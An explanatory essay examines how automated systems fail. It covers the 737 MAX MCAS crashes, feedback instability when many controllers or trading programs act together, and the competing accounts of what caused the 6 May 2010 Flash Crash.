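Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, Lion Air flight 610 on 29 October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 on 10 March 2019. The crashes killed all 346 people on board, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *A Gap*. Both involved the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that lowered the nose when the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) became too high. The MAX needed MCAS because its large engines, mounted further forward than on earlier 737s, tended to push the nose up at high angles of attack.

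MCAS acted on readings from a single angle-of-attack sensor. In normal operation, MCAS lowered the nose, the measured angle fell, and MCAS stopped. If the sensor gave a high reading regardless of the aircraft's true angle, lowering the nose did not reduce the reading, so MCAS could not detect when it had lowered the nose enough.

Each activation could move the horizontal stabiliser, the adjustable part of the tail, by up to 2.5 degrees. The pilots could interrupt it with their trim switches, but it could start again five seconds after they released them. If each activation moved the stabiliser 2.5 degrees and the pilots reversed only 2, after four rounds the stabiliser would be 2 degrees further towards nose-down than at the start, although no activation had exceeded its limit.

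In its safety assessment, Boeing relied on pilots to break this cycle. According to Flying, Boeing assumed that they would easily recognise an MCAS fault as a runaway stabiliser, an emergency they already knew, and so did not train them on MCAS specifically. Boeing also assumed that they would respond in about four seconds, but a US congressional committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds in a simulator and had called the result catastrophic.

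The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined these assumptions in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). Boeing's simulator tests had moved the stabiliser as a faulty MCAS would, but had not reproduced the false sensor reading that would cause the movement. The test pilots therefore did not face the reading's other effects, such as a shaking control column and warnings about airspeed and altitude. *Aerospace America* reports that in the two accidents, the combination of alerts added to the pilots' workload and did not prompt them to carry out the correct procedure immediately. The NTSB asked regulators to require manufacturers to assess how pilots respond to all the alerts that a fault can trigger.

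Indonesia's final report on the Lion Air crash, published in October 2019, named nine contributing factors, including Boeing's assumptions about pilots, the reliance on a single sensor and the lack of information about MCAS in manuals and training. The report also criticised a repair shop's miscalibration of the sensor, which read about 21 degrees too high, the airline's maintenance records and the crew's handling of the emergency. Boeing could not count on every crew to respond as it had assumed. The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times before handing control to the first officer, whose corrections were too short. On the aircraft's previous flight, a crew facing the same fault had switched off the electric trim, with help from a third pilot in the cockpit, and landed safely.

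The Ethiopian crew also switched off the electric trim. By then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the manual trim wheel far enough. After they restored the electric trim, MCAS pushed the nose down again. Ethiopia's final report, from December 2022, lists the repeated MCAS commands as the most probable cause of the crash.

The NTSB agreed that MCAS had played this part but disputed two other points. Ethiopian investigators blamed the false sensor reading on electrical faults dating from the aircraft's manufacture, while the NTSB concluded that an object, most likely a bird, had struck the sensor. The NTSB and its French counterpart, the BEA, also thought the report gave too little attention to the crew, who had left the engines at take-off thrust. The cause of the false reading matters little to the design of MCAS, since a system that relies on one sensor is vulnerable to both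 kinds of damage. The crew's actions matter more, because they might have been able to trim by hand if they had controlled their speed better. Boeing's assumption was still unsound, because a safety assessment has to allow for crews who make mistakes when facing several alarms at once.

### MCAS after the redesign

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved a revised MCAS in November 2020. The revision mainly adds limits that a reader can check without knowing the aircraft's aerodynamics.

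| What the limit covers | Original MCAS | Revised MCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor input | One angle-of-attack sensor | Two sensors; MCAS stays off for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees with the flaps up |
| Repetition | Could activate again after each correction by the pilots | One activation each time the angle of attack becomes too high |
| Authority | Up to 2.5 degrees per activation, with no effective limit on the total | Never more than the pilots can counter by pulling back on the control column |

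Under the new rules, MCAS stops acting if the two sensor readings conflict, so it doesn't have to work out which one is right. Pilots can fly the aircraft without it. Ariane 5 could not have used the same response, because it could not steer without its inertial units. Comparing two sensors also fails to catch a fault that affects both in the same way, as happened with Ariane's inertial units. Two sensors that freeze at the same wrong angle would still agree. The other two limits help in that case by restricting what MCAS can do with a false reading.

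### What the three failures have in common

All three systems largely did what their designers had specified, but the main protection in each depended on the assumption that failed. The X-15's gain circuit relied on a signal that saturation could hide, and Ariane 5's backup ran the same software as the active unit. On the 737 MAX, the crew was the last protection, and the false reading that triggered MCAS also triggered alarms that made the crew's task harder.

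The failures were also confined to single vehicles. The Lion Air crash did not cause the Ethiopian one; both aircraft had the same flawed design, and a false sensor reading triggered the failure in each. Investigators could trace each sequence through one machine, and one manufacturer could change the software while regulators kept the fleet grounded. When trading firms or power companies run separate systems that react to one another, a dangerous feedback loop can span several organisations, and perhaps none of them has the information or authority to correct it alone.

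## Why do errors spread when many automated systems act at once?

Several controllers can make a shared system unstable even when each has a correct model of its own effect. Suppose N controllers regulate the voltage at the same substation. Each knows that one unit of its action changes the voltage by b kilovolts, and each removes half of the deviation at every step (a = 0.5), but none allows for the others. Their corrections add up, so the deviation follows

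x(t+1) = (1 − 0.5·N)·x(t)

| Controllers | Multiplier per step | What happens to a deviation of 6 kilovolts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | Halves at each step |
| 2 | 0 | Disappears after one step |
| 3 | −0.5 | Overshoots, then fades |
| 4 | −1 | Swings between 6 and −6 indefinitely |
| 5 | −1.5 | Grows to −9, 13.5, −20.25 and beyond |

Five correct controllers acting together produce the same swings as the single controller that underestimated its effect by a factor of 2.5. Engineers who tested them one at a time would find nothing wrong, because each alone has a gain margin of 4. Testing two together would give even better results. Delay reduces the number of controllers that can safely act together. If the measurements are one step old, two controllers are at the edge of instability and three diverge.

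Each controller can detect that its prediction was wrong but not why. With b = 2 and a deviation of 6, each applies −1.5 units and predicts that the voltage will fall by 3 kilovolts, but it falls by 15, which takes the deviation to −9. An adaptive controller that attributes the whole fall to its own action will raise its estimate of b to 10. If all five do this, each responds a fifth as strongly to a given deviation, and the next step takes the deviation from −9 to −4.5. Their estimate of b is wrong, but the loop is stable while all five stay connected. If four then disconnect, the last one removes only a tenth of the deviation per step.

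The Cournot model in economics has a similar threshold. In this model, firms choose how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. Each firm chooses the output that would be most profitable if its rivals repeated their last output. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Oscillations in Cournot Games with Best Response Strategies*, recount that Palander and Theocharis independently found that two such firms settle at an equilibrium, three oscillate without end and larger numbers are unstable. If each of N firms produces one unit more than its equilibrium output, each responds to its rivals' N − 1 extra units by producing (N − 1)/2 units less than its equilibrium output. The multiplier is therefore −(N − 1)/2, which reaches −1 with three firms.

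Weaker responses can restore stability, but they must become weaker as the number of firms grows. In *Dynamics and Stability in Retail Competition*, Villena and Araneda (2015) give a condition from the economist Fisher for firms whose costs include d times the square of their output. This added cost makes the firms adjust less. With N firms, the equilibrium is stable if d exceeds (N − 3)/2, so d must be above 1 for five firms and above 3.5 for ten.

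The same problem occurs in physical control systems. Solar inverters, which connect solar panels to the grid, can each adjust their output to correct the local voltage. In *Real-Time Local Volt/VAR Control Under External Disturbances with High PV Penetration*, Singhal, Ajjarapu and Fuller (2017) say that the standard version of this control is prone to voltage oscillations and that its settings are hard to choose when conditions such as cloud cover change.

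Errors can also grow along a chain in which each controller reacts only to the one in front. *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data* (2019) fits a model to road tests of an electric luxury car whose cruise control adjusts to the vehicle ahead. In the fitted model, a disturbance grows as it passes back through a line of these cars. If each car braked 10 percent harder than the one in front, the tenth car behind the leader would brake about 2.6 times as hard as the leader.

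### Traders who mistake one another for the market

The adaptive controllers above treated the unexplained change as an effect of their own actions and acted more cautiously, whereas Bayraktar and Munk's traders attribute it to the market, which can make them trade faster.

Each trader in the model has a position to close by the end of a fixed period and weighs expected revenue against the risk of holding that position. Some of its trading is done to close the position on time, and the rest follows its estimate of the drift, which is the pressure other investors put on the price. A trader that learns from prices revises this estimate using the part of the price change that its own expected impact does not explain. That part includes the impact of all the other traders, some of whom are making the same calculation.

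Bayraktar and Munk derive a crash condition for learning traders who share the same parameters, apart from their starting positions and their first estimates of the price and the drift:

ν²·(K·η̃ − η)·tanh((T/2)·√(κ/η)) / √(η·κ) > 2

Here tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1 as the quantity in its brackets grows. The other symbols, with the values from two of their examples, are:

| Symbol | Meaning | First example | Second example |
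|---|---|---|---|
| ν² | Variance of each learning trader's initial estimate of the drift; a higher value means it revises the estimate more readily | 2 | 3 |
| K | Number of traders who learn from prices | 2 | 2 |
| η̃ | True temporary price impact of each of these traders | 1 | 0.5 |
| η | Temporary impact each of them assumes for its own orders | 0.75 | 0.2 |
| T | Length of the trading period | 1 | 1 |
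| κ | Aversion to the risk of holding a position | 5 | 1 |
| | **Left side of the condition** | **1.11: no crash** | **4.33: crash** |

The condition describes a feedback loop. Suppose all K traders are trading at speed v. Their orders together move the price by ½·K·η̃·v, of which each trader expects to have caused only ½·η·v. It treats the other ½·(K·η̃ − η)·v as a sign of drift and trades faster in that direction. If Φ is the extra speed it adds for each unit of unexplained price change, the speeds must satisfy

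v = p·v + r, where p = ½·(K·η̃ − η)·Φ

and r stands for all other influences on v. Solving for v gives r/(1 − p). Φ falls to zero by the end of the period, because a trader who must soon finish has little time to profit from a trend. If p starts above 1, it must therefore pass through 1 on its way down, and at that moment no finite speed satisfies the equation. The left side of the crash condition is simply twice the initial value of p.

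With the first example's parameters, tanh(1.291) is about 0.859 and √(0.75 × 5) is about 1.936, so the left side is 0.8876 × (K − 0.75). It equals 1.997 with three learning traders, just below the crash threshold, and 2.88 with four. Three would also cause a crash if the trading period were 1 percent longer.

This can happen even when every trader is right about its own impact. If every trader in the first example knew its temporary impact exactly (η = η̃ = 1), the left side would be 0 for one trader, 1.44 for three and 2.17 for four. As with the voltage controllers, the group is unstable even though each member is right about itself. In the second example the traders badly underestimate their impact, but one of them alone would give only 1.62, so the crash requires the second trader.

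Lower responsiveness helps here too. Halving ν² in the first example raises the number of traders needed for a crash from four to six.

In the second example, the price diverges about 27 percent of the way through the trading period, with little trading. Bayraktar and Munk rely on simulation for this example because their proof does not cover permanent-impact values like the ones it uses. The proof does cover a variant in which the traders know their permanent impact exactly. In that variant, the left side is still 4.33, but trading volume diverges along with the price. Random noise determines whether the price shoots up or collapses, and in one simulated run it rose sharply before collapsing.

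The model leaves out much of a real market. It has no liquidity providers, the traders who routinely offer to buy and sell, so nobody can absorb the orders or make matters worse by withdrawing. Bayraktar and Munk cite a study in which vanishing liquidity may have contributed to 38 percent of mini-flash crashes from 2006 to 2011. The traders in the model also send all orders to one venue. The parameters are illustrative and not chosen to match a particular crash, so the jump from three traders to four doesn't show how many programs a real market can hold. The term K·η̃ − η probably does carry over to real markets, and it grows with the number of traders even if no individual's error gets worse.

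### Forced sales

Some automatic sales do not depend on an estimate of the drift. A fund that borrows to invest usually has to keep its leverage (its assets divided by its equity) within a limit. Suppose a fund has assets of 100 and equity of 20, so it owes 80 and its leverage is 5, the maximum its lender allows. If prices fall by 4 percent, its assets are worth 96 and its equity is 16, which raises its leverage to 6. With equity of 16 it can hold assets of only 80, so it has to sell 16. This forced sale is four times the loss, whereas at a leverage limit of 2 it would equal the loss.

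The limit protects the lender if the fund can sell at the current price. This assumption is a model of the market that omits price impact. Suppose that every 8 units sold lower the price by 1 percent, and that each fund completes its sales before the price moves. Selling 16 units lowers the price by another 2 percent, which forces the fund to sell a further 6.4 units. Later rounds of selling shrink quickly, and the price ends about 7 percent below where it started.

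Suppose three identical funds hold the same assets. The same 4 percent fall makes them sell assets worth 48 in total, which lowers the price by 6 percent. The next round of selling lowers it by 7.2 percent. Later falls are smaller, but only because the funds have less left to sell. The price ends about 25 percent down, and each fund's equity has fallen from 20 to less than 4. Each fund followed a limit that looked reasonable for one fund, just as each voltage controller had a reasonable gain.

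### Contagion through shared holdings

Real funds hold different portfolios that overlap, so a sale by one can hurt another that owns only some of the same assets. Paulin, Calinescu and Wooldridge (2018), in *Understanding Flash Crash Contagion and Systemic Risk*, simulated 50 funds and 50 assets to see how far such losses spread. Each asset had its own market, with simulated traders based on the behaviour of real ones during the 2010 Flash Crash. A fund had to sell when its leverage rose more than a set tolerance above its starting level, and defaulted when its losses exceeded its capital.

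Paulin and colleagues began each run with a sale of one asset that was large enough to cause a flash crash in its price, defined as a fall of 5 percent within five minutes. They recorded a default cascade when more than 5 percent of the funds defaulted. They measured leverage as loans divided by capital, so the fund with leverage of 5 in the example above would have leverage of 4 on their scale.

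Higher leverage made cascades more likely and made flash crashes spread faster. The change was abrupt. Over most of the range tested, either nearly all funds survived or nearly all defaulted. Larger funds were also more dangerous, because they had more to sell. Cascades were less likely and flash crashes spread more slowly when funds had more tolerance, meaning they could exceed their starting leverage by more before having to sell. In one set of runs, flash crashes almost stopped spreading once this tolerance reached 3 percent.

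Diversification, the share of the 50 assets that each fund held, had a less regular effect:

| Loans divided by capital | Effect of holding more assets |
|---|---|
| 3 | Cascades become more likely |
| 2 | Cascades become more likely as funds go from one asset to 5–10 percent of them, then less likely |
| 1.5 | The benefits begin at a lower level of diversification, and no cascades occur once funds hold at least 75 percent of the assets |

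A fund that holds more assets sells less of each one when it gets into trouble, but its sales affect more markets. At low leverage, the sales are small enough for those markets to absorb. At high leverage, they can cause a crash in every asset the fund owns, so diversification only spreads the losses to more markets. When cascades occurred, all the funds usually failed unless diversification was very low.

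Crowding, in which funds favour the same assets, was usually harmful, but at the highest leverage it sometimes made a cascade less likely. Paulin and colleagues traced this to assets in which the crowded funds had invested little, because a crash in one of them did less damage. The benefit disappeared when the researchers made the funds divide their money equally among their assets. It was also unreliable, because many cascades began in assets in which the crowded funds had little invested.

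They also found that when each seller in a single market limited its orders to a fixed share of recent trading volume, crashes became more likely as the orders came closer together in time. Two such sellers have exactly the same effect as one that places orders twice as often. A limit that is safe for one program may therefore be unsafe when a second program uses it in the same market.

The simulation is good evidence that borrowing limits and shared holdings are enough to spread a crash, but it does not show how much leverage would make a real market crash. Its traders follow simple rules and its funds have no spare cash. The funds also cannot bet on falling prices, so Paulin and colleagues do not claim to explain the losses at quantitative funds in August 2007. They ran each combination of settings only five times in their widest search, but used 100 runs for the results on diversification.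 Because the simulated crashes spread within minutes, Paulin and colleagues suggest that precautions may work better than intervention once a crash has begun.

### Load shifting in power grids

Power grids can spread a failure or absorb it. *Systemic Risk in Ecology and Engineering* (2007), part of a conference report from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, points out that the load from a failed part does not always overload the rest. Redistributing that load effectively across the network spreads the stress and makes a wider failure less likely.

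Suppose five identical power lines run side by side, each able to carry 100 units. If each carries 75 and one fails, the other four take on 18.75 units each and carry 93.75, so they hold. If each carries 85, the other four must carry 106.25 and all of them fail. The network can survive the loss of one line only if each line carries at most 80 units. With two lines the limit would be 50, and with ten it would be 90. Adding lines therefore lets the network run closer to its capacity, but if the load is above the limit, more lines fail.

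Leverage plays a similar role in Paulin and colleagues' simulation because it determines how much a troubled fund passes on. Spreading that amount over more assets helps if each market can absorb its share.

The comparison is limited because a forced sale creates new losses for everyone who owns the asset, including funds with no debt, whereas the load from a failed line stays the same size as it moves. Engineers can also measure how much a line will carry, but a market's capacity depends on buyers, who may withdraw when prices fall.

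Dividing a network into separate compartments can stop a failure from spreading, but according to the New York Fed report, an isolated part is less able to withstand a shock. In finance, the wrong divisions could also keep out buyers who would have replaced lost liquidity. In the five-line example, isolating each line would prevent a chain of overloads, but any customer whose line failed would lose power.

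### When different models help

Using different programs might keep them from all making the same mistake at once. In the New York Fed report, the ecologist Simon Levin argues that diversity helps natural systems survive change, and that a system whose parts are too alike cannot adapt. But the same report notes that ecologists have not agreed on whether diversity makes an ecosystem more stable, partly because they disagree about what "stable" means. Mathematical work in the 1970s suggested that a more diverse system is less likely to return to its equilibrium.

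Whether differences between automated systems help depends on what differs. Different gains do not help if the total stays the same. Five voltage controllers that try to remove 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 percent of a deviation still remove 250 percent between them, so each round of corrections multiplies the deviation by −1.5.

Differences between the controllers' estimates can even make the swings worse. Suppose the true b is 2, and two controllers estimate it as 1 and two as 3. The average estimate is correct, but the two low estimates cause more overreaction than the two high ones prevent. Together the four controllers remove 267 percent of the deviation, so the swings grow. If all four had the right estimate, the swings would stay the same size.

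Differences in traders' opinions and holdings do not necessarily stop errors from spreading either. In Bayraktar and Munk's second example, one learning trader starts with shares to sell and expects the price to rise, while the other starts with shares to buy back and expects it to fall. Both still trade in the same direction, at ever higher speed. The crash condition does not depend on these differences, because both traders respond to the price in the same way. Liu and colleagues also find that Cournot firms with different costs can still oscillate permanently.

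Acting at different times is more promising. If the five voltage controllers take turns and each measures the result of the previous correction, the deviation halves at every turn, falling from 6 to about 0.19 after all five have acted. According to Liu and colleagues, Cournot firms that adjust at different times also reach their equilibrium. But the measurements have to be recent. With readings three turns old, the voltage loop becomes unstable again even though the controllers take turns.

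It also helps if some participants ignore the shared signal. A trader in Bayraktar and Munk's market who follows a fixed schedule still moves the price, but does not count towards K. Replacing one of the four learning traders in the first example with such a trader brings the left side back to 1.997. In a real market, a program that bought when prices fell far enough would help more, because it would trade against the others. Adding more firms that license the same software does not provide this benefit.

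For funds, the important differences are in what they own. In Paulin and colleagues' simulation, cascades were least likely when each fund held a single asset that few or no others held. Diversification within each fund makes funds more alike, because funds that all own a little of everything have the same portfolio. A regulator who encourages diversification may make individual funds safer but also more likely to sell the same assets at the same time. The simulation suggests that this tradeoff is worthwhile at low leverage but not at high leverage.

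Reducing every system's gain is more dependable than relying on diversity. If each of the five voltage controllers removed only 10 percent of the deviation, together they would remove half, and the loop would stay stable with up to 19 of them. A grid operator can require the plants connected to its network to use such a setting. Singhal and colleagues propose instead that each inverter keep adjusting its own settings using only local measurements. Traders face a harder problem because each profits by acting before the others and none can see how strongly the rest will respond. In Bayraktar and Munk's model, traders do not know how many others there are.

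## What caused the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, and how do investigators know?

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by 5 to 6 percent within minutes and recovered almost as quickly, although no news could explain either move. The Dow Jones index was down nearly 1,000 points at its lowest and closed 348 points down. Five months later, the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees US futures markets, published a joint report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). It traces the crash to a large automated sale in a market already short of buyers. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints the staff's summary, which gives parts of the sequence second by second.

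### From 2:32 to 3 p.m.

Worry about Greek government debt had unsettled markets since the morning. By 2:30 p.m. New York time, unfilled buy orders for E-mini futures had shrunk from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion. The value of these contracts follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, and selling them is a quick way to protect a portfolio of shares against a fall.

At 2:32, a mutual-fund company began selling 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, for that purpose. The regulators did not name the company, but Mother Jones (2010) identified it as Waddell & Reed Financial of Kansas. Its program sold at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. In an earlier sale, the company had combined manual trading with several programs that took price and time into account, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.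 This time the whole sale took about 20 minutes.

The first buyers included long-term investors and high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade very often but hold little at any moment. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between linked markets, also bought E-mini futures while selling the matching shares or SPY, a fund that holds the S&P 500 companies and trades like a share. Their trades spread the fall from the futures market to the share market.

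The high-frequency traders accumulated about 3,300 contracts and then, between 2:41 and 2:44, sold about 2,000 of them. The E-mini price fell about 3 percent in those four minutes. With few other buyers left, the high-frequency traders began passing contracts to one another, which the regulators called a "hot-potato" effect. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, 49 percent of the market's volume, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The price dropped another 1.7 percent. By 2:45:28, the remaining buy orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 percent of the morning's level.

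At that moment the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), where E-minis trade, halted trading for five seconds. Its Stop Logic mechanism guards against chains of stop orders. A stop order turns into a sale once the price falls to a set level, and that sale can lower the price enough to trigger the next stop order. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, gives the E-mini's limit for such a chain as 6 index points in either direction. During the halt, traders could enter, change and cancel orders, but no trades took place until an auction had set a new price. Trading resumed at 2:45:33, the price steadied, and the recovery began soon afterwards.

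Trading in many individual shares was at its worst after the futures had started to recover. The first fall had triggered automatic pauses in many firms' trading systems, and staff had to work out whether the prices were real, whether the exchanges would cancel trades, and whether some catastrophe had happened that they hadn't heard about. Many firms withdrew. Others offered to trade smaller amounts or at worse prices, and dealers sent the exchanges small investors' orders that they would normally have filled themselves.

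In securities with no real buyers left, sell orders were filled at stub quotes, which are placeholder prices far from the market that dealers post only to meet a duty to quote at all times. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities, all made between 2:40 and 3:00 at prices at least 60 percent away from their 2:40 levels. But over 98 percent of the shares traded in those 20 minutes changed hands within 10 percent of the 2:40 price.

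### The error in the selling rule

Trading volume can be high even when there are few buyers who intend to hold, because a trade with someone who resells a second later adds to volume without absorbing any of the selling. The program's limit of 9 percent of volume was therefore less cautious than it looked. Its own sales and the resales they provoked raised the volume, which made it sell faster.

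A simplified calculation shows how strong this feedback loop can be. The numbers are an illustration and not estimates for 6 May. Suppose unrelated trading accounts for 20,000 contracts a minute, and each contract the program sells changes hands h more times within the same minute. If V is the total volume in a minute and S is the program's sales, then

S(t) = 0.09·V(t−1)

V(t) = 20,000 + (1 + h)·S(t)

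The program sells 1,800 contracts in its first minute, whatever the value of h. After that, the resales make a large difference.

| Resales of each contract (h) | Program's sales in the tenth minute | Time to sell 75,000 contracts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 2,000 | about 38 minutes |
| 5 | about 3,900 | about 20 minutes |
| 9 | about 11,700 | about 10 minutes |

Although the number of investors who want to keep the contracts is the same in every row, the program sells almost four times as fast with nine resales as with none, because it treats resales the same as demand. Each minute's extra volume is 0.09·(1 + h) times the last minute's, where h is the number of resales per contract, so volume would grow without limit if h were above about ten. Without resales, the program's own sales raise volume by only about 10 percent. The rule is therefore fairly harmless in a market of long-term investors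 but dangerous when fast traders resell contracts to each other.

In every case, a cap of 2,000 contracts a minute would have kept the sale close to the speed in the first row. Setting such a cap requires choosing a maximum acceptable selling speed, but it doesn't require a better model of liquidity.

The error in the rule is clear, but how much it contributed to the crash on 6 May is uncertain. In a 2014 draft, Kirilenko and colleagues report that volume per minute during the crash and recovery was nearly eight times its level earlier in the day. Some of that increase was unrelated to the program. By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, while other long-term sellers had together sold about 45,000 more than they bought.

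### Was one order enough?

The CFTC and SEC collected records on more than 19 billion traded shares for their *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). According to Euromoney's *FX comment* (2010), they also had the best prices on offer for over 7,800 securities, on each exchange, for every millisecond of the day. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* describes how they found the seller. Of the some 250 firms that had traded E-minis between 2 and 3 p.m., they examined those with the ten largest positions on each side. One firm had only sold, from 2:32 to 2:51.

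This search identifies the largest seller, but there is a largest seller every day. To show that this seller's order caused the crash, the regulators relied on the timing, the order's unusual size and speed, and a plausible mechanism. They did not claim that the order would have been enough to cause a crash in a calm market. Bart Chilton, then a CFTC commissioner, wrote the next day in a statement titled *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit" (Chilton, 2010).

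Two details in the regulators' summary support that caution. Traders had executed two single-day sales at least as large in the previous 12 months, one of them for the same company. Also, after the five-second pause, the program sold its remaining 40,000 contracts in under six minutes, more than twice as fast as during the fall, while prices were rising. Once buyers had returned, prices could evidently rise despite a large, fast sale that ignored price, so the shortage of buyers must have mattered at least as much as the sale.

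CME Group, which owned the exchange and had an obvious interest in the question, disputed that the futures market was the weak point. It compared the range of E-mini and SPY prices within each minute. The two ranges were similar at 2:30, but around 2:45 to 2:50 the E-mini's was as little as a fifth of SPY's. CME Group inferred that the futures market was deeper and more resilient. However, those minutes fall almost entirely after the exchange had paused E-mini trading, so they are poor evidence about how the fall began.

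Kirilenko and colleagues relay a more specific objection from the data firm Nanex, which argued that the large seller never submitted marketable orders, meaning orders that trade immediately against waiting buyers. If the program had only posted offers and waited for others to accept them, it could hardly have pushed the price down through the remaining buy orders. But Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen studied the program's own trading and found that half of its orders were market orders, which trade at once at whatever price is available. This seems to contradict Nanex's claim that the seller never submitted marketable orders, though it also means that the program was less aggressive than the phrase "without regard to price" suggests.

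### What the fast traders did

Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, with an account number for each buyer and seller. More than 15,000 accounts traded. The researchers first identified intermediaries, which are accounts that bought and sold repeatedly but kept their holdings close to zero relative to their trading. They used only data from the three days before the crash, so a firm that changed its behaviour on 6 May would still be in the group.

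| Category | Definition | Behaviour on 6 May |
|---|---|---|
| High Frequency Traders | The 16 most active intermediaries | Never held more than about 4,000 contracts; sold about 2,000 shortly before the pause |
| Market Makers | The other intermediaries, about 190 on an average day | Never held more than 1,500 contracts; kept what they had bought until after the pause |
| Fundamental Buyers and Sellers | Accounts whose net purchases or sales for the day were at least 15 percent of their trading | Sales exceeded purchases by about 30,000 contracts as prices fell |
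| Opportunistic Traders | Accounts that fit no other category | Bought most of that excess, probably while selling shares |
| Small Traders | Accounts that traded fewer than 10 contracts in the day | Less than 1 percent of volume |

The two groups of intermediaries together never held more than 6,000 contracts on any of the four days, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000, or even the excess of 30,000. The researchers then compared the second-by-second changes in each group's holdings with changes in the price. This relationship was the same during the crash as on the previous days for High Frequency Traders, but it changed for Market Makers.

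Fast traders may still have contributed to the crash despite the first result, because behaviour that does little harm in a calm market may do a lot in a thin one, just as a voltage controller with a fixed gain becomes unstable when the grid responds more strongly. The 2014 draft describes one such behaviour. Fast traders often take the last few contracts available at a price just before the price moves, which speeds up the move by a few milliseconds. In a market with little left to buy or sell, they do this more often, and the price moves further.

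Kirilenko and colleagues made more modest causal claims over time. In 2011, they concluded that high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse. In their 2014 draft, they wrote that these traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it. In the final journal article, they reported how holdings and prices moved together and explicitly avoided causal inferences, because holdings and prices affect each other. They also changed the subtitle from "The Impact of High Frequency Trading on an Electronic Market" to "High-Frequency Trading in an Electronic Market".

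The study is probably the best evidence on who traded with whom, but it covers only completed trades in a single futures contract. It does not show cancelled orders, and a sudden cancellation of buy orders could matter as much as a sale. It also does not independently confirm the official account, because the regulators based their description of the futures market partly on an early version of the paper. The study became harder to check when the CFTC cut off academic access to the data after the first results came out.

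### Fragmented markets

In the official account, arbitrageurs spread the selling from futures to shares. Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, suggest that arbitrage between the markets broke down. If arbitrageurs stop trading, a seller of E-minis can reach only the buyers in the E-mini market, even if others are willing to buy the same exposure through SPY. A large sale in one market then becomes extremely costly.

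The two accounts could both be right about different minutes. E-mini and SPY prices each fell by about 3 percent between 2:41 and 2:44, which is consistent with a working link between the two markets. The regulators suggested that in the final seconds prices may have moved too fast for arbitrageurs to keep buying. Menkveld and Yueshen call their own evidence "suggestive". Even a working link might not have helped much at the very end, because at 2:45:28 the buy orders waiting for SPY were equivalent to only about 1,200 E-mini contracts, though new orders might have followed and there were also buyers for individual shares.

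Fragmentation in a second sense, the trading of one security on many exchanges, may help explain the absurd prices. Kirilenko and colleagues cite Ananth Madhavan, who found that trading was relatively fragmented in the exchange-traded funds that traded at stub quotes. This kind of fragmentation cannot explain the first fall, in E-minis, because they trade only at the CME.

### The case against Navinder Sarao

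In April 2015, British police arrested Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded E-minis from his home in London. farmdoc daily (2015) reports that the US Justice Department brought criminal charges against him and the CFTC brought a civil case, both centred on spoofing. According to the CAIA Association, he had apparently used a program to place the deceptive sell orders. The prosecution's theory was that these orders arrived at the wrong moment, when the large sale was already under way. In its complaint, quoted in Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters*, the CFTC said that his activity "directly contributed" to the crash.

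Sarao's orders and cancellations could show what he did, but not how other traders would have behaved without him. To test whether he caused the crash, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, used data that Kirilenko and colleagues lacked: a millisecond-level record of all orders, not just completed trades. They concluded that Sarao was highly unlikely to have caused the crash, and that unsettled market conditions and the Waddell & Reed sale were enough to explain it.

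Part of their evidence, quoted in WatersTechnology's *(Still) Deconstructing the Flash Crash*, is that sell orders increasingly outnumbered buy orders in the hour before the crash, but only at prices far from the current one. Such orders are unlikely to trade soon, so other traders have less reason to react to them. The argument is reasonable but incomplete, because the CME showed traders the orders at up to ten price steps from the last trade, and programs could have reacted to some orders that were not close to the current price.

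Aldrich and colleagues' conclusion is also compatible with the CFTC's wording, because two other causes may have been enough to crash prices without Sarao's spoofing, and the spoofing may still have made the fall somewhat deeper. Sarao pleaded guilty to wire fraud and spoofing in 2016. His plea established that he had tried to deceive other traders, but not whether prices would have crashed that day anyway.

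### Sequence, mechanism and necessity

Most of the disagreement is about causes, because the trading records establish the sequence of events well. They show when the program started, who bought from it and when the exchange stopped trading. Kirilenko and colleagues' data record times only to the second, but the exchange numbers the trades within each second. The order of events is harder to establish across markets in Chicago and New York, because of different data formats and transmission delays.

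In Paulin and colleagues' simulation, sellers who limited their orders to a share of recent volume could crash a market, which makes the mechanism in the official account more credible. But a simulation's results depend on how its traders react to falling prices, and accounts of the real crash differ on how traders reacted.

To show that a cause was necessary, investigators would have to know what would have happened without it. They cannot find this out by subtracting the program's sales from the total, because without those sales other traders would have bought and sold different amounts. By 2:45, long-term sellers had sold a net total of more than 80,000 contracts, including the program's 35,000, and long-term buyers had bought about 50,000. Subtracting the program's sales would put the buyers slightly ahead and make the program look necessary, but many of the buyers presumably bought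 because the price had fallen, and some sellers sold for the same reason.

The closest comparison to the company's sale on 6 May is its own earlier sale, in which it sold the first 75,000 contracts over five hours. Both the selling rule and the state of the market were different, however, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. Using the same rule in a calm market, or a slower rule on a day as volatile as 6 May, would separate them, but no exchange would agree to the second experiment and nobody has found a natural experiment that would do the same.

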